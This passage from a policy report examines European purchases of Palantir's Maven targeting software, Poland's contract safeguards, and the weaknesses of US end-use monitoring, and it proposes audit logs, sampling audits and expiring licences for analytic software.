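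All three bought directly from Palantir rather than through Foreign Military Sales, so the US government is not a party to the contracts. *Why are European governments reevaluating their agreements* (Desmarais, 2026) quotes a description of the British contract that does not name Maven but covers "strategic, tactical and live operational decision making" at all levels of secrecy. Desmarais also reports that Denmark signed a seven-year deal for Maven and Foundry, Palantir's general data platform.

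### Poland's terms

Poland's cyber command signed a memorandum with Palantir in 2024, and in October 2026 the radio station RMF FM revealed that they had also signed a confidentiality agreement. In early November, activists and some politicians marched to the presidential palace to demand a public, independent audit and a parliamentary debate before any purchase, according to *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system* (2026), a report in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita. The ministry relied instead on checks by its own intelligence services and military staff.

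Poland and Palantir signed the deal on 27 November. Warsaw Business Journal's *Experts criticize Poland’s deal with Palantir* (2026) reports that the five-year term starts only when the cyber command puts the system into service. The ministry negotiated the contract under public procurement rules, and the state's legal office approved it. The system, codenamed Saturn, will run on classified and open networks and help detect objects and select targets. Its users will include the General Staff, the operational command and the Territorial Defence Forces, a volunteer branch of the military.

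The ministry has described these terms:

- The armed forces own the data, encryption keys and servers, and the system runs on their own closed infrastructure.
- Palantir has no remote access and cannot shut the system down from outside.
- Palantir cannot change the software on its own in ways that break these rules, according to Geekweek Interia's *Polska armia kupiła od USA kontrowersyjny system sztucznej inteligencji* (2026).
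- The ministry's cyber incident team logs and monitors every operation, according to Faisal (2026), in *Poland Signs $300 Million Palantir Deal*.

Defence minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz called Poland's deal much better than Britain's, according to NCZAS.INFO's *Kontrowersyjny ruch resortu Kosiniaka-Kamysza* (2026). Poland will pay about $60 million a year. Britain pays £60 million a year if its contract lasts four years, as Croft wrote, or £80 million if it lasts three, as Desmarais wrote. The comparison means little without knowing how many users and functions each price covers.

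Wojciech Klicki of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, warned that the purchase would deepen dependence on the United States and weaken the prospects of European competitors.

### Counting Palantir's European customers

Palantir does not disclose its European customers. Follow the Money, a Dutch investigative outlet, led journalists from 18 countries who searched public documents, questioned governments and sometimes used freedom of information laws. They found national contracts in at least 11 European countries, including Britain. Armed forces used the software in eight of those countries and national police in five, according to VSquare's *European Countries Spend at Least €1.4 Billion on ‘Dangerous’ Palantir* (2026), which republished the findings.

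The number of countries and the €1.4 billion total are both minimums, since intelligence agencies rarely publish contracts. That summer, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told shareholders that the company supported "clandestine institutions" in Europe. The total also came out a month before Poland signed.

Britain probably accounts for most of the money. *‘A new kind of power’* (Brommersma and Cadwalladr, 2026) puts Palantir's British contracts at nearly £1 billion, or about €1.15 billion. If the two totals count contracts the same way, Britain's share is roughly four-fifths, and the other ten countries together spent a few hundred million euros.

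Some European customers depend on Palantir much more than it depends on Europe. Grasso (2026) reports in *Armies, healthcare systems and intelligence services* that Karp said the company's growth in Europe "sucks". Palantir expected more than $8 billion in revenue in 2026, and Poland's yearly payment would be less than 1% of that. A European government that threatens to leave therefore has little bargaining power unless others join it.

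### Refusals and reversals

Swiss authorities turned Palantir down at least nine times over seven years, the Swiss magazine *Republik* and the research group WAV reported in December 2025. *UK Urged to Review Palantir Contracts* (Abdullahi, 2025) reports that officials feared damage to their reputation and, above all, that US agencies could access military data. An internal army report warned that American law could force the company to hand over data even from servers in Switzerland. Palantir went to court to make *Republik* publish its reply and lost, according to Rzeczpospolita.

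Germany's military had a similar objection, though it was more concerned about company staff than about servers. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who leads its cyber forces, said in April 2026 that letting company staff into national data sets was "unthinkable" at present (Grosswald, 2026). The military is considering European products, including one from the French company ChapsVision. Police in several German states still use Palantir's software.

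Denmark's reason was political. Brommersma and Cadwalladr report that Denmark abandoned a major Palantir purchase, although talks were at an advanced stage, after President Trump threatened to take over Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom. This may be a different purchase from the seven-year deal that Desmarais says Denmark now wants to replace with local software. If it is the same deal, the two accounts conflict on whether Denmark had signed. Denmark had already rejected the American Patriot air defence system in September 2025. The Stimson Center, a Washington research group, argues that the threats have made Danish officials doubt whether they can rely on American supplies.

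Spain signed a €16.5 million contract in 2023 but has decided not to renew it, and its government promises a domestic alternative. In *No place for Palantir in a democratic Europe!* (2026), campaigners led by Global Justice Now say that Spain has also barred state companies from signing new Palantir contracts. They cite the cost of leaving a supplier that several parts of a state rely on, and Trump's readiness to use trade as a weapon.

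Britain is reconsidering some of its contracts with Palantir, but the defence contract remains in force. A parliamentary committee called the government's reliance on the company an "unacceptable point of weakness" and wanted the health service to switch to a British supplier when its contract ends in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, was reportedly considering British alternatives in October. London's City Hall blocked a £50 million contract between Palantir and the Metropolitan Police. Palantir sued, claiming that City Hall had broken its own rules, but settled and paid its own legal costs.

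The Netherlands has used Palantir on a small scale since 2010. In June 2026 its state secretary for defence, Derk Boswijk, said that a full alternative must be available within two years.

*Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) reports that Karp has accused European officials of recklessness for turning away from American technology. At the Warsaw signing he said that Poland's enemies shouted loudest against Palantir. His remark does not address the Swiss army's or the German admiral's objections about access to data, though it may be true of Russian propaganda.

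### What a locally run copy solves

Poland's arrangement answers some of these objections. The table compares it with a service that Palantir hosts.

| What the buyer fears | Hosted by the supplier | Run by the buyer on a closed network |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier reads the data | Possible | Prevented, if supplier's staff stay out |
| US authorities get the data from the supplier | Possible | Prevented, because the supplier has none |
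| Supplier cuts off access | Possible at once | No remote switch, but the licence runs out |
| Supplier stops sending updates | Possible | Possible |
| Satellite images or allied intelligence stop | Possible | Possible |
| Supplier hides a function in the code | Possible | Possible, but harder to use from outside |

Encryption protects records in storage, but a program has to decrypt them before it can search or merge them. Whoever administers the running server can therefore read the data, whichever country the server is in. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that a US company controls, even if it is stored abroad. The Swiss objection is therefore strong against a system that Palantir hosts or administers, but much weaker if Polish soldiers can run the system with their own keys and without Palantir's engineers. The ministry has not explained who will connect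 new radars or repair the system when it fails.

The network also cannot be completely closed. Poland chose Maven partly because it works with NATO's commands, and sharing a picture of the battlefield with them means sending data out. Palantir still may not see that data, but Poland no longer has sole control over who has access to it.

Updates are harder to guarantee. Palantir owns the source code, so Polish programmers cannot fix a security flaw or add a major function themselves. Detection models also go out of date. In Ukraine in 2022, the Maven team had to retrain its models to recognise tanks in snow. A closed system would receive each update on a physical disk or through a guarded connection, and Polish staff would have to test it first. The ministry bars Palantir from making changes on its own, which protects Poland from unwanted updates but does not ensure that it gets the ones it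 wants. The US government could also stop updates by suspending any export licence they needed.

If this happened, Saturn would keep merging reports and drawing maps, but its security would weaken and it would recognise new Russian equipment less reliably. In a long war, this decline could matter nearly as much as a shutdown.

Maven also depends partly on data and models from outside the program. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's accounts on a satellite image service, and a local copy of Maven would not have restored access. Other companies supply the language models in newer versions of Maven. In February 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using models from Anthropic, which had refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. He gave the Pentagon six months to replace them. An ally that relied on the same models could face a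 similar choice despite having no part in the dispute.

Moving off Palantir's software is slow even when a government wants to. A buyer can take its raw records, but it has to rebuild in the new system the objects, links and approval steps that its staff created in the old one. France's domestic intelligence agency adopted Palantir in 2016, after the Paris attacks, as a stopgap until French companies could offer a replacement. In December 2025 it renewed the contract for another three years. The Dutch target of leaving within two years is therefore ambitious, although Dutch use is small.

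### When the buyer fears the supplier

Export licences and end-use promises are designed for a trustworthy supplier and a customer who may not be. The European buyers worry about the supplier instead, and protecting them from it makes it harder for the supplier to prevent misuse. Microsoft could cut off an Israeli intelligence unit because it hosted the unit's files, and the Americans could deactivate the key cards for Ukraine's rocket launchers. The Polish contract removes this kind of control, so if a future Polish government misused Saturn, Palantir could not see or stop it.

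That possibility has a precedent in Poland, where an earlier government used the Pegasus spyware on opposition politicians and others. In 2024 the prosecutor general reported that Polish services had used it on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Polish media reported that the manufacturer, NSO Group, had let Poland's licence lapse in late 2021, when Israel shortened its list of approved countries. Saturn is a military system and is not meant for breaking into phones, but its ability to merge records would also be useful for domestic surveillance.

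Polish courts, parliament and auditors would have to provide the check that the supplier gives up. This is reasonable for a democracy, and few European voters would want Palantir or the White House to supervise their army. But the demonstrators asked for this kind of domestic check when they requested a public audit, and the ministry did not grant one before signing. If a seller gave the same terms to a government without independent courts, nobody could intervene.

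### Washington's sales drive

Since 2025, US policy has aimed to sell more defence equipment abroad, and to sell it faster. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up approvals of foreign defence sales, identify priority partners and products, and ask Congress to raise the value above which it must be notified of a sale. He also asked the Pentagon to plan for exports when it designs new equipment.

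A second order, in July 2025, promoted exports of the "American AI technology stack". It required the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. Selected packages can receive government help, including loans, loan guarantees and support from US diplomats. The applications listed in the order are mostly civilian, such as health care, education and farming, but customers in those fields often buy the same kind of data platform that police and armies use. Packages must still comply with export controls.

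In November 2025 the Pentagon moved the agency that runs Foreign Military Sales and the agency that reviews sensitive technology exports from its policy office to the office that buys weapons. Supporters expected the move to connect foreign orders with factory planning. The move also put officials who may need to object to a sale under managers whose main job is production.

The America First Arms Transfer Strategy, which Trump ordered in February 2026, gives priority to partners that spend more on their own defence, matter to US military plans or help the American economy. It also calls for a catalogue of weapons that the United States wants its allies to buy, and for simpler procedures for retransfer and for the closest form of end-use monitoring.

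These orders matter less to Maven than to missiles, because the European buyers went directly to Palantir. They may affect software mainly by putting licensing officials under pressure to approve sales quickly and by having ambassadors promote American products. Faster approval answers allies' old complaint about delays, but it doesn't reassure Denmark, which doubts that the United States will remain a dependable supplier after the sale. The administration weakens its own sales campaign by threatening Danish territory.

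### Shared systems and faster decisions

NATO and Poland both argue that allies fight better when they share a system. General Wiesław Kukuła, Poland's chief of staff, said the software would bring Poland closer to NATO and that time and distance matter especially on the alliance's eastern border. The argument is plausible because officers who know the same program can work together without converting files, and a Polish report of a missile launcher could appear quickly on a NATO commander's map.

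Allies can share data without buying from the same supplier. NATO publishes common data formats, and Ukraine's Delta system has exchanged data with allied systems at NATO's annual testing exercise in Poland. Germany, which has one of Europe's largest armed forces, has refused Palantir for its planned military cloud, so NATO will have to connect Maven to other products anyway. If several armies use the same product, one security flaw or political dispute could also affect them all at once.

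The evidence on speed is better, although most of it comes from users and officials. *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026), an article on a site that campaigns against US wars, quotes a *War on the Rocks* analysis of the attack on Iran in February 2026. According to the analysis, US forces used Maven, with Anthropic's model Claude, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The pace was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Poland would be defending itself against a larger army and has far fewer aircraft and missiles than the United States, so finding targets faster would help it only when it had weapons available to fire at them.

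Kosiniak-Kamysz exaggerated when he said Ukraine could not have survived without Maven, and so did Karp when he called it the only system of its kind tested in combat. Neither claim accounts for Delta, which Ukrainian units have relied on throughout the war.

### Audit trails and civilian deaths

In November 2026 Palantir began to emphasise the protection of civilians. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) connects this to the company's need for support in a divided Washington. Whatever the company's motive, software could help protect civilians by preventing some kinds of mistakes made in the past.

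In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military's investigation found that the crew had sent the coordinates to headquarters about a minute before firing, but nobody there noticed that they matched a hospital on the no-strike list. A program that compares every proposed target with that list could have raised an alarm in seconds. Shared systems could also help with late warnings. In August 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. CNN reported that the CIA had warned of civilians at the site, but too late to stop the missile.

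The strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, points to the limit of such checks. Weeks reports that it killed at least 120 children and lists the school among the targets that Maven produced, but he does not show that the software selected it. The preliminary inquiry reportedly blamed out-of-date data. If a database still lists a school as a military site, an automatic comparison will find no conflict. Faster processing also leaves less time for someone to check a recent photograph.

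Faster targeting can also raise total civilian deaths even if each strike kills fewer people. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes that kill an average of 0.4 civilians each, or 40 in all. New software halves the average to 0.2 but lets the army strike 300 targets in the same period, so the total rises to 60. Whether the extra deaths were avoidable depends on whether the additional strikes shortened the war or replaced more destructive attacks. Testing Palantir's claim would require data on the number of strikes, the deaths per strike and the commanders' rules, for similar operations with and without the software. No government that uses Maven has published such a comparison.

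The claim about audit trails is easier to accept, because Maven tags its data and Palantir's targeting products can log each change. A log records which image an officer saw, when, and who approved the strike. It cannot show whether the officer looked carefully, and it helps the public only if someone independent can read it. In October 2026 Antiwar.com, which also published Weeks's article, carried a report that the Pentagon planned to withhold its findings on Minab until after the midterm elections. In 2025 the Pentagon had also begun dismantling the offices it had created to study and reduce civilian harm, which left fewer people to learn from the logs.

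Poland's logs will stay with the ministry. The cyber incident team that monitors them is trained to look for intruders, and the ministry has not publicly assigned anyone to review whether officers chose lawful targets.

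## End-use monitoring and what audits have found

Poland will not share the logs of its Maven system, but a government that receives American missiles must let US officials into its storerooms to count them. These inspections work reasonably well for objects with serial numbers, if inspectors can reach them. They reveal very little about how a foreign force uses what it receives, which matters most when the item is software.

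### What recipients promise

A government that receives an official US transfer promises to use the item only for authorised purposes, not to pass it to anyone else without written US consent, and to guard it about as well as the United States would. It must also let US officials observe how it uses the item.

Of the promises a recipient government makes, the one about how it will use the equipment is the loosest. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) explains that when an agreement names no purposes, those allowed by the Arms Export Control Act apply, including legitimate self-defence and internal security. A ministry that searches its records for protest organisers can call that internal security. In a similar case GAO describes, a foreign government was suspected of misusing an aircraft, but the State Department found no violation because the contract had not clearly limited its use.

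A violation that is "substantial", either in the quantity involved or in the seriousness of its consequences, should end further sales until the president decides that the violation has stopped. But the president can let cash sales continue by certifying that stopping them would significantly harm US security.

### How the checks work

In 1996 Congress required a monitoring programme that gives "reasonable assurance", as far as practicable, that recipients keep these promises. The Pentagon and the State Department split this work, through programmes called Golden Sentry and Blue Lantern respectively.

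| | Golden Sentry, routine | Golden Sentry, enhanced | Blue Lantern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | All defence items and services from government-to-government transfers | 19 types of sensitive item in 2025 | Commercial exports licensed by the State Department |
| Frequency | One item or group of items per country each quarter | Every item on delivery, then once a year | Selected cases, before or after shipment |
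| Main question | Does the item seem to be in the right hands and in proper use? | Is each serial number present and the store secure? | Is the buyer genuine, and did the goods arrive? |

Military staff at US embassies carry out Golden Sentry checks. For routine checks, they have no dedicated funding and can use any available source of information, according to GAO's *Excess Defense Articles* (2025). Officials in Greece said they might complete a check after seeing American equipment in a military parade. The form includes a question about whether the recipient used the item as intended, but seeing a vehicle in a parade can show only that the intended army still has it.

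For enhanced monitoring, officials certify each storage site, compare serial numbers with a central database and inspect locks and fences. An earlier edition of the rules from DSCA, the Pentagon agency that runs Golden Sentry, required the first inventory within 90 days of delivery. Inspectors could also seal missile containers, which saved work the following year.

### Is analytic software on the list?

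No public document shows that enhanced monitoring covers a data fusion or targeting platform, or that either programme has ever inspected one. Either may still have happened. The full list of items under enhanced monitoring is on a site that requires a military identity card, and officials can add an item for a single sale.

Nearly all the public entries are hardware, including night vision devices, Javelin anti-tank missiles and shoulder-fired air-defence missiles. DSCA also added a laser system that protects aircraft from missiles and the card that holds its classified data. The card is the closest known entry to software. All controlled encryption equipment also gets enhanced checks, so an inspector might visit a server room to account for an encryption device without looking at the analytic software running there.

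New criteria make a change unlikely. DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) carries out part of President Trump's February order on arms transfers. Officials considering an item for the list must weigh whether its loss would reveal critical military technology, compromise secure communications or give attackers an easily hidden weapon. A fusion platform might qualify because of its code, but the inspections would then protect the code from America's enemies. None of the criteria concerns what the recipient might do to its own citizens. The Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* interprets the order's instructions on monitoring mostly as deregulation.

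Much analytic software also falls outside both programmes. Only Blue Lantern could apply to the Maven purchases by Poland, Britain and NATO, and only if Palantir needed a State Department licence. The Commerce Department makes its own checks on civilian and dual-use exports, but it has no licence file to work from when software is exported without a licence.

### How 158 incidents came to light

In February 2025, DSCA's tracker listed 158 possible violations, most of which the State Department had learned about since 2019. GAO tallied how some of them were discovered. The last column of the table covers whether misuse of a police database could be discovered the same way.

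| How officials learned | Incidents | Typical discovery | Would it work for software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient reported it | 15 | Lost items, storage problems | Rarely, if the government itself ordered the misuse |
| News or social media | 12 | Published reports or pictures | Yes, if someone leaks |
| DSCA visits | 4 | Poor storage, unapproved repair shops | Only if visitors can read the logs |
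| Intelligence | 2 | Not described | Possibly |
| Other routes, mainly embassy staff | About 125 | Another unit's markings on a vehicle, missing night vision devices | No, because nothing visible changes |

The figures cannot show how often recipients break their promises, because embassy staff decide for themselves what to report. The State Department has given them no clear guidance. In four countries, staff said that before reporting a weak lock, they might ask the recipient to fix it. A defence official said colleagues might not report badly stored night vision devices, to avoid damaging relations with the host government.

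The State Department often failed to follow up incidents reported to it. Of the 105 closed cases, only 32 had a clear finding in the tracker. Another 53 cases were still open, 23 of them more than three years after the department received the report. One case concerned an American anti-tank missile in an adversary's hands. The tracker marked it closed, but the official responsible said he had never investigated it. Another official could not remember a report that a military vehicle had reached a terrorist organisation.

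GAO examined 12 incidents in 12 countries more closely. While these incidents were under investigation, US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those countries without a reliable record of the buyers' conduct. Some of the allegations may have been minor or false, so not every sale should necessarily have been stopped.

The law requires the State Department to tell Congress promptly about a substantial violation that "may have occurred", but officials usually waited until they had confirmed one. The department has reported three violations since 2019. Two, both in the same country, involved vehicles that an armed group had obtained, and the third involved poor security. None involved using equipment for an unauthorized purpose. The department accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, which include written rules for investigations and reports to Congress, but all six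 were still open in April 2026.

### The Guatemalan Jeeps

In August 2018, armoured Jeeps drew up outside the Guatemala City offices of a UN-backed anti-corruption commission on the day President Jimmy Morales announced he would not renew its mandate. The Pentagon had given the Jeeps to Guatemalan task forces to fight smuggling. It cut off aid to the task forces the following year.

An inventory would not have revealed the misuse of the Jeeps, because Guatemala still had them and the right forces were driving them. Officials knew about it because it happened on a city street in front of cameras. In a 2022 report on aid to Guatemala and its neighbours, GAO concluded that the Pentagon had not designed its monitoring to detect this kind of violation, and recommended that it find out whether Golden Sentry gave reasonable assurance that recipients used equipment as intended.

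In September 2024, Pentagon officials said they were working with the State Department on a study of the programme, but GAO still listed the recommendation as unfulfilled in December 2025. The Pentagon rejected a second recommendation, for clearer rules on recording allegations of misuse, saying its guidance already covered the subject. GAO later found that DSCA staff recorded incidents inconsistently, which made trends hard to see. The State Department was developing its own system for tracking cases, but other work had delayed it.

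In 2023 the State Department introduced a procedure for reports that a foreign force may have harmed civilians with American weapons. Officials determine whether an American item was involved, assess whether the recipient broke its agreement and decide how to respond. This comes closer than anything in Golden Sentry to checking what equipment is used for. But it begins with a report of harm, and a person arrested because of a software match may never learn that the software was involved.

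### Monitoring during wars

Even counting equipment is difficult during a war. The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (DODIG-2026-033, 17 December 2025) assessed how well US officials tracked sensitive items there. The public version is partly redacted and does not name the items.

According to the Dayton Daily News, 44% of the items available for inspection had up-to-date checks in November 2024, down from 69% before the war in Gaza. The rest were more than 30 days overdue. The war, travel restrictions and a shortage of staff kept inspectors away. *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025) adds that officials could not track 42 deliveries of more than four million munitions, largely because Israel had already sent much of the equipment into combat.

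US Central Command and DSCA, which should have noticed the problem, had not inspected the embassy team. Both agreed to do so in 2026, remotely if necessary. The Jerusalem Post notes that incomplete monitoring does not imply that Israel misused the weapons. Complete monitoring would not have ruled out misuse either, because the inspectors looked for missing items and did not study how targets were chosen. Their checks also would not have covered Israel's own Lavender and Gospel programs or its contracts with American cloud companies.

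The record in Ukraine is more encouraging. In January 2024 the inspector general reported that, as of June 2023, inventories were overdue for about $1 billion (59%) of the $1.7 billion in listed items sent there. The Pentagon then added staff and did more checks, and The Intercept (2025) reports that later reviews found marked improvement. By December 2024 the inspector general's office had completed five evaluations, the latest being *Follow-Up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (DoD OIG, 2024).

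A 2022 DSCA rule change also helped by letting recipients in war zones carry out inventories themselves and send in the results. The United States gave Ukrainian troops barcode scanners for this. Self-reporting is a reasonable way to count missiles when the recipient wants more of them and inspectors can visit some sites later. It would be much weaker evidence of how surveillance tools are used, because a government that misuses a database has a strong reason not to report it.

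### Blue Lantern results

The State Department started more than 390 Blue Lantern checks in 82 countries in fiscal year 2025, up from 292 in 70 countries the year before, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*. Officials judged 27% of closed cases unfavourable, down from 36% in 2024.

Officials choose which cases to check, so the fall does not show that exports in general became safer. They compare the names on licence applications with a watch list of about 295,000 entities. In 2025 they reviewed 173,514 possible matches and started about one check for every 445, although many of the matches were probably different people or companies with similar names.

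The most common reason for an unfavourable result was refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. Others included an unreliable foreign company, goods that officials could not trace and poor storage. These reasons mostly concern whether the buyer is who it claims to be and whether it has received the goods. Blue Lantern can expose a front company that orders targeting software for someone else. But none of these reasons would apply if a real interior ministry bought a program and used it against journalists.

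### Leahy vetting

The Leahy laws bar US security assistance to a foreign unit if there is credible information that it has committed a gross violation of human rights, which in practice usually means torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance or rape. Before a training course or equipment delivery, the US embassy submits the names of the unit and its commander, and officials there and in Washington search for allegations against them. A barred unit can become eligible again if its government takes effective steps to bring those responsible to justice.

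Vetting under the Leahy laws works best for a training course with a list of students. It does not follow software or data. The laws generally do not apply to equipment that a government buys with its own money, which excludes most commercial software. A platform in a ministry's data centre can also serve dozens of units, so vetted analysts might find a suspect's address and send it to an unvetted squad, which could then make the arrest without using any American equipment. Unlawful surveillance is also not among the violations that usually lead to a ban.

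Congress has tried to deal with equipment that officials cannot trace to a unit by having the State Department give the recipient government a list of barred units, which the government agrees in writing to keep the aid from. This promise could be easier to enforce for software than for ammunition, because every user needs an account and an administrator can refuse one to a barred unit. But the administrator works for the recipient government and cannot stop a colleague from passing on the software's results.

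Officials may also take years to reach a decision, and a software company can release several new versions in that time. In 2025 the State Department's inspector general found hundreds of possible Israeli violations in Gaza that would take "multiple years" to review, according to The Washington Post's *Classified US Report Finds Backlog of Hundreds of Possible Israeli Human Rights*. The officials who described the classified findings said the process deferred to the Israeli military.

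### European checks

Most European governments have relied on assessing the buyer before they grant a licence. Switzerland began inspecting some arms after delivery when Swiss hand grenades sold to the United Arab Emirates turned up in Syria in 2012. Germany adopted a similar policy in 2015 and carried out its first inspection, in India, in 2017. Its checks focus on small arms in countries outside the EU and NATO.

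These inspections are much rarer than American ones and have the same weakness, because inspectors only compare serial numbers with a delivery list. The EU's dual-use regulation does not require exporting governments to inspect surveillance software after delivery, and the EU's Africa fund had no such requirement either.

### Why counting fails for software

An inventory can reveal a diverted missile, but copying a program leaves the original where it was.

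Suppose an inspector returns to the police ministry in the Varga example, which bought its platform with two servers. She finds both, with the right serial numbers, in a locked room. Since her last visit, the ministry has:

- copied the program and its records to a third server at another agency
- created 50 accounts for the president's political staff
- imported an opposition party's membership list
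- lowered the alert threshold from 70 points to 60, so that the younger Varga, who has 65, now triggers an alert
- sent a list of names to a militia

The site still passes inspection. Checking a digital fingerprint of the program's files, which changes whenever the code does, would not help much, because legitimate updates also change it and the ministry made the last four changes without altering the code. There was a related problem in Afghanistan, where a list of lost scanners would not have identified the people whose records were on them.

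### Usage logs

The inspector would learn far more from a log of the system's activity. It would need to record each search, the user, the stated reason, and every new data source, threshold change and bulk export. DSCA already has a basis for asking for such a log, because its *End Use Monitoring (EUM)* allows electronic monitoring of some items as a condition of approval and requires the recipient to pay for controls that go beyond the normal inspections.

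Secrecy is the strongest objection, since a foreign power could learn from a search log whom the recipient suspects. Swiss and German officials turned Palantir down partly to prevent that kind of exposure. A supplier could ask for summary data without names, such as the number of accounts, the databases connected and the current threshold. In the example, this data would reveal the political accounts, the party list and the lower threshold. It would not reveal the third server, which would no longer send reports to anyone, or who received the exported names.

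A recipient could also delete embarrassing entries before anyone asked to see them. Software can make this detectable:

1. At the end of each day, the system calculates a short fingerprint from that day's log and the previous day's fingerprint.
2. The ministry sends only the fingerprint to an outside body, which cannot work out the contents from it.
3. During an audit, the auditor recalculates the fingerprints from the full log.

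If someone removes a search made on 3 March, every fingerprint from that date on will differ from the outside body's copy. The method protects only what the system recorded, so officers could still avoid it by copying the data to another program.

### Independent audits

A person still has to read the log and judge whether the searches were proper. Nobody can read millions of entries, but a random sample can be enough to find a common abuse. If a share q of all searches is improper, the chance that a sample of n searches contains at least one is:

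chance of finding one = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If 1% of searches are improper, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. At 20 minutes per search, reviewing the sample would take 100 hours. If only 0.1% are improper, the same sample has a 26% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require reviewing 2,995 searches, which would take about 1,000 hours.

Political spying may be rarer than that, so auditors could also review every search for people whom police seldom have reason to investigate, such as judges, opposition politicians and reporters. Such a review might have raised questions about the Colombian intelligence officers who spied on Supreme Court judges, but only if they had used a logged system. Officers can also enter a false reason for a search, so auditors would need to check some entries against the case files.

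Sovereignty is less of an obstacle if the auditors come from the recipient's own country. In the Netherlands, an independent committee, the CTIVD, can examine the intelligence services' systems directly, which shows that secrecy does not rule out real access. A domestic auditor could send the supplier a short statement on whether it had found serious misuse. Golden Sentry offers some precedent, since NATO members check their own American encryption equipment under their own rules. But the governments most likely to misuse a platform often have no independent auditor. In those cases, a supplier could insist on a foreign or international team, though the government might well refuse.

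If a team of five domestic auditors cost $1 million a year, that would add less than 2% to what Poland will pay each year for Maven, but it would be nearly three times the highest annual fee for the UN's goTravel software. Small recipients would need to share auditors, or donors would have to pay for them as part of the aid.

### Expiring licences and remote suspension

Software with a time-limited licence stops working on a set date unless the supplier issues a new key, so the supplier must regularly decide whether to continue. This suits countries where the government may change suddenly. With one-year keys, the EU could have ended the use of any software it had supplied to Niger within 12 months of the 2023 coup, without anyone entering the country.

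A key could run out during a war, or a supplier could withhold it to win an unrelated dispute. It would be safer to end only updates and support and leave the system's basic functions running, but a police force could then keep using it for years. Renewal could also become automatic. US officials approved $46 billion in sales to countries with unresolved cases, so an expiry date would achieve little without a rule that delays renewal while a serious allegation is open.

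Remote suspension is faster, and Microsoft has shown that it works for a hosted service. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had pointed it to the misuse, so suspension depends on some other way of finding misuse. Buyers also have good reason to fear a remote switch, because an enemy could try to hack it and a future American president could use it as a threat. Poland refused to accept one. The supplier could make suspension less arbitrary by agreeing with the buyer in advance on the grounds for it, a short period for the buyer to reply, and a panel that both governments appoint. Even with these safeguards, a remote switch may be too dangerous for a weapon-targeting system in a country under attack.

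The terms should therefore depend on the recipient. A democratic ally with working courts can reasonably keep its own keys if it gives a domestic auditor access to the full log. For a police force with no independent oversight, the supplier should keep the service on its own servers or issue short licences, and should require an outside audit before renewal. These terms would raise the price and lose some sales, perhaps to Chinese companies that ask for less. They would need to be in the original contract, along with a precise list of permitted uses, because the supplier loses most of its bargaining power on delivery. Some governments would reject any audit. Under Blue Lantern, refusal to cooperate is already grounds for an unfavourable finding, and officials could apply the same rule before they approve the export of a surveillance platform.
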